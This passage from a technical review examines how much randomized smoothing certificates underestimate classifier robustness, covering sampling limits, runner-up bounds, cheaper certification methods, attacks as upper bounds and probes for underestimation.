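The ceiling in the middle column grows only as the square root of log n. Reaching 5σ takes 24 million copies, and reaching 6σ takes 7 billion. With 100,000 copies, lowering the confidence to 99% raises the ceiling only to 3.91σ.

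This ceiling explains why Cohen and colleagues certified no ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0 with σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, no image could have a certified radius above 0.95 at that noise level, however robust the network was. Their certified accuracy curves fall gradually, then drop to zero at the ceiling because the number of copies, n, is finite.

In the right-hand column, sampling loss is already small at 10,000 copies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses this loss by treating the observed vote share as a Gaussian variable and replacing Φ⁻¹ with a simpler function. With the first approximation alone, the loss is about

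3.09σ √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and 3.09 corresponds to 99.9% confidence. Ten times as many copies therefore remove about two thirds of it. The approximation fails near unanimity. If every copy votes for A, the estimated error is zero and the formula gives no loss at all, when the actual loss may be unlimited.

### What ignoring the runner-up costs

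Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A, as the short formula does, can remove most of the radius. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the short one only 0.25σ. The radius shrinks because information is lost. Without p_B, the consistent set also includes classifiers with a much stronger runner-up. Estimating p_B requires no further runs of f, because the same votes include counts for every class.

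Finding an upper bound on p_B takes more statistical care, because the class that comes second in the sample may not be the actual runner-up. One solution is to compute a bound for every class and divide α among them (the Bonferroni correction). This works because the chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their separate chances. But with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each bound gets a failure probability of one in a million, which makes the intervals about 54% wider.

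Delattre and colleagues reduce this effect by grouping classes. From 100 pilot copies they form three buckets: the leading class, the second class, and all the others together. If the others have more votes in total than the second class, the algorithm moves some of them into buckets of their own. It then draws fresh copies and computes one bound per bucket. No class can be more probable than the bucket that contains it, so the largest upper bound among the rival buckets is also an upper bound on p_B. On ImageNet the algorithm usually formed three to five buckets. The guarantee for each input still holds because the failure probabilities add up to at most α.

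With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the methods compare as follows. In the first column, the leading class has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%.

| Method | 60% against 10% | All votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| Short formula | 0.21σ | 3.20σ |
| Full formula, α divided among 1,000 classes | 0.70σ | 2.99σ |
| Full formula, five buckets (first column) or three (second) | 0.71σ | 3.16σ |
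| Full formula, α divided in two | 0.72σ | 3.17σ |

Delattre and colleagues reject the last method, citing a counterexample in which the intervals don't have the promised coverage. That objection applies if all the intervals must hold at once, but a certificate doesn't require that. Once a separate pilot sample has fixed A, the actual runner-up is one particular class, even though we don't know which. The largest upper bound is at least as large as the bound for that class, which fails with probability at most α/2. The bound on p_A also fails with probability at most α/2, so the certificate is valid with probability at least 1 − α.

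For the divided vote, using the full formula in any form gives almost all of the gain. Delattre and colleagues tested their method on 500 ImageNet images with σ = 0.5. They say it combines the strength of the Bonferroni method at large perturbations with that of the short formula at small ones. At the very largest radii, the ranking of the methods must change because the short formula has the highest maximum certifiable radius.

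### Cheaper sampling and the guarantee for each input

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies. Some faster methods still compute the radius from actual votes. For example, a program can stop sampling once the result is clear, or use fewer copies for easy images. The guarantee for each input still holds if the confidence bound accounts for the stopping rule. An ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound assumes a fixed sample size, so it can be wrong more often than its stated error rate if the program checks repeatedly and stops at a favourable moment. Confidence sequences hold at every sample size at once, so they remain valid whenever the program stops.

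Three proposals from 2026 go further and avoid most or all of the noisy runs.

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image. They compare its predictions with sampled votes on separate calibration images and find an offset that makes the predicted p_A low enough on nearly all of them. Certifying a new image then takes one run of the second network. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, which used up to 10,000 copies, and the computation saved matched the computation used for training after about 100,000 images.

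Park and colleagues' method doesn't keep the guarantee for each input. With ordinary sampling, the 0.1% risk comes from the noise and applies to every image separately. In their method the risk is an average over images, so the prediction may be too high for a particular image every time. Their proof also assumes that the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, which may not be true if an attacker has already altered it. Since the predicted share can't exceed 1, subtracting the offset also limits the radius. An offset of 0.01 would limit it to 2.33σ, which is lower than the limit for 1,000 noisy copies.

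*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses an even simpler test, such as whether the network's top score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved with a prediction that an attacker has changed. This guarantee covers altered inputs if the originals come from the calibration distribution, but it doesn't hold for each input or class individually. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the results were as follows.

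| Method | Images certified | Runs of the network per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Simple test alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Simple test first, sampling if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

Fifty of the runs in each row determine the smoothed classifier's answer. The 5% limit is a share of all images, so if the test approves 56% of them, up to 9% of the approved images could be wrong. In the combined method, only the images that go on to full sampling have individual guarantees.

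In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the network with an approximation that treats everything before the last layer as linear near the image. They use it to derive an approximate distribution for the class probabilities, draw samples from that distribution, and apply the Clopper-Pearson formula to get a lower bound on A's share. They report that certification takes almost ten times less computation than usual and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices.

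The Clopper-Pearson step in Lin and colleagues' method covers only the error in sampling from the approximation, so it does not by itself support their statement that the method preserves the formal guarantee. More samples would bring the estimate closer to the share of noisy inputs that the approximation assigns to A, which can differ from the share that f assigns to A. The guarantee for each input therefore holds only if the radius accounts for a proved bound on that difference. Such a bound is hard to get from a linear approximation, which is justified for short noise vectors, because a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 has a length of 13.9.

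### Attacks as upper bounds

If an attack changes the answer of g at distance s, and enough fresh noisy copies confirm the new answer, the true radius is at most s. A certificate shows that the true radius is at least R, so an attack that succeeds at a small multiple of R limits all three losses together.

Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25. For images that it classified correctly with a certified radius R at 99% confidence, they searched for adversarial perturbations within 1.5R and within 2R. The attack took 20 steps of length 0.1, each in the direction that most increased the network's average loss, as estimated from 1,000 noisy copies of the image. The attack succeeded for 17% of images within 1.5R and for 53% within 2R.

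If the network had been linear, a perfect attack would have succeeded every time at 1.5R. Either most of these images are more robust than that, or the attack missed the perturbations that work. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to suspect that it missed them, because the attack maximises the average loss, which can rise when a few noisy copies get extremely bad scores, even if few votes change. They say that effective attacks on smoothing were outside the scope of their work. The two percentages are therefore lower bounds on the share of images with true radii below 1.5R and 2R.

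How well a successful attack separates sampling loss from information loss depends on the vote. Suppose p_A is 0.9 and 90% of 100,000 copies vote for A. At 99% confidence R is 1.27σ, so an attack that succeeds at 1.5R puts the true radius below 1.90σ. Sampling loss is then about 0.01σ and information loss at most 0.62σ. If all the copies vote for A, R is 3.91σ and an attack that succeeds at 1.5R puts the true radius below 5.87σ, but we can't tell how much of the gap between R and the true radius comes from each loss. If the actual p_A were 0.99995, nearly all of the gap would be information loss. If it were 0.99999999, the exact certificate would be 5.61σ and most of the gap would be sampling loss.

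A failed attack rules out only the perturbations it tried, so the true radius could be 1.01R no matter how many attacks fail at 2R. Trying every perturbation, as in the exhaustive search on MNIST digits, is impossible in a continuous space. Attacks can still be improved, and Cullen and colleagues note that an attacker who can see the certificates can skip the regions certified to contain no adversarial examples.

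### Attacks that need thirty times the certified radius

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, found a much larger gap. They ran three black-box attacks, which use only the class the classifier returns, on 200 random ImageNet images, with up to 2,000 queries per image. The average perturbations from these attacks were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii.

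The factor of 30 can overstate how far true radii exceed certified ones, because noisy votes can make the attacks fail. All three attacks locate the decision boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the distance between an input with the original answer and one with a different answer. Near the boundary of g the vote is almost even, so a classifier that counts only a few noisy copies returns a nearly random answer, and the search goes wrong. One attack sometimes crashed for this reason. Maho and colleagues found that their classifiers resisted all three attacks better with fewer noisy copies. The true radius of g doesn't depend on the number of copies, so the added resistance must come from the attacks failing.

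The certified radii were also small. Maho and colleagues used σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.15 on a network trained without noise. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the certified radius is at most 0.19 at the lower noise level and 0.57 at the higher one.

Their results also show that a larger certificate need not make a network harder to attack. Retraining with noise allowed them to use σ = 0.25, which gave larger certified radii than σ = 0.15 without retraining, at about the same accuracy. The attacks needed perturbations of about the same length against both smoothed networks. Against one of the attacks, the retrained and smoothed network was less robust than the original network without smoothing.

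Maho and colleagues also object that a certificate concerns the ideal g, while users get a vote over finitely many noisy copies of the input. Just inside the certified radius, A's probability may be barely above one half, so a finite vote will often be wrong. A majority of 1,000 votes is right 99.9% of the time if A's probability is at least 0.55, but guaranteeing 0.55 instead of one half shortens the certified radius by 0.13σ. Cohen and colleagues instead let the classifier abstain when the vote is too close, though an attacker can cause abstentions. On unaltered ImageNet images, the classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

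### Attacks on a different target

Some comparisons use attacks that weren't designed for the smoothed classifier, and these overestimate its robustness. Maho and colleagues give an example with one image. They found a nearby perturbation that reached the boundary of f and continued in the same direction. The smoothed classifier changed its answer only about 4.0 further on. An approximate formula from reliability engineering helps to explain this. At a distance βσ from the boundary of f, it gives the wrong class a share of

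Φ(−β) × the product of 1/√(1 + βκ_i) over the other d − 1 directions,

where κ_i is the curvature of the boundary in direction i, in units of 1/σ. On ImageNet there are 150,527 of these directions. If the boundary curves away from the image so slightly that βκ_i is 0.00001 in each of them, the wrong class still loses more than half its share.

Delattre and colleagues compared their Lipschitz-based estimates with accuracy under attack, but they didn't attack the smoothed classifier directly. They acknowledge that their measured accuracy is therefore probably slightly too high.

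The same caution applies outside image classification. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested smoothed language models that detect attacks in network traffic, using σ = 0.25 and 200 noisy copies. Robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every case, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to the confidence bound, which is conservative with so few copies. At 99.9% confidence, 200 copies can't certify a radius above 1.83σ, or 0.46, so sampling loss plausibly explains part of the gap.

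But the robustness figure covers only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy covers all inputs. If a model were 80% accurate and no attack ever succeeded, the two figures would differ by at least 20 points even with perfect certificates. The attacks were also designed on another model and bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, while the certificates were for the ℓ2 norm. The paper therefore presents the comparison as a consistency check.

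### A probe that detects underestimation

Ettedgui and colleagues look for information loss without an attack. They keep the input fixed and widen the noise. If A's share doesn't fall as the noise widens, they conclude that the certificate underestimates the classifier's robustness at that input.

When the noise is spread evenly over a ball and the perturbation is very short, moving the ball changes its contents only at the surface. The worst classifier returns A on the half of the surface that faces away from the perturbation and B on the other half. Widening the ball therefore adds a thin layer in which A has half the volume, and since p_A is above one half, A's overall share falls. If A's share under f rises instead, A must have more than half of the surface, so f can't be the worst classifier.

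Ettedgui and colleagues also state the result for longer perturbations, but it can fail for them. Take noise uniform on a disc of radius 1 in two dimensions, and a perturbation of length 0.5. Let f return B throughout the crescent that the moved disc gains and on enough of the overlap to make p_A equal to 0.55, and let it return A everywhere else. The move lowers A's share to 0.24, the largest drop the certificate allows. Yet A has 58% of a thin ring just outside the original disc, so slightly wider noise raises its share. The test therefore detects a loss at short perturbations, but that loss may be absent at longer ones.

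They applied the test to three CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with uniform noise of radius 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. For each image, they compared A's share at the training radius with its share at a radius 0.05 larger. The share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The test concerns a gradual increase in the noise radius, but in 3,072 dimensions only about 10⁻²⁴³ of the noise at radius 0.30 falls inside the original region at 0.25. A higher share at 0.30 shows that the share rises somewhere between the two radii, so the certificate is not exact at some radius in that range, though not necessarily at 0.25. The count also includes every image whose second estimate was higher, with no margin for sampling error. If the two true shares were equal, chance alone would make the second estimate higher for up to half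 of the images.

Even when the loss is real, the test doesn't measure its size, because a rise of a tenth of a percentage point counts the same as a rise of ten points. A falling share also doesn't show that the certificate is exact. Suppose A fills a disc of radius 0.9 around x, and the noise is a disc of radius 1. A's share is 0.81 and falls as the noise widens, so the test detects no loss. But a perturbation of length 0.1 leaves the share at 0.81, while the certificate allows for a fall to 0.75.
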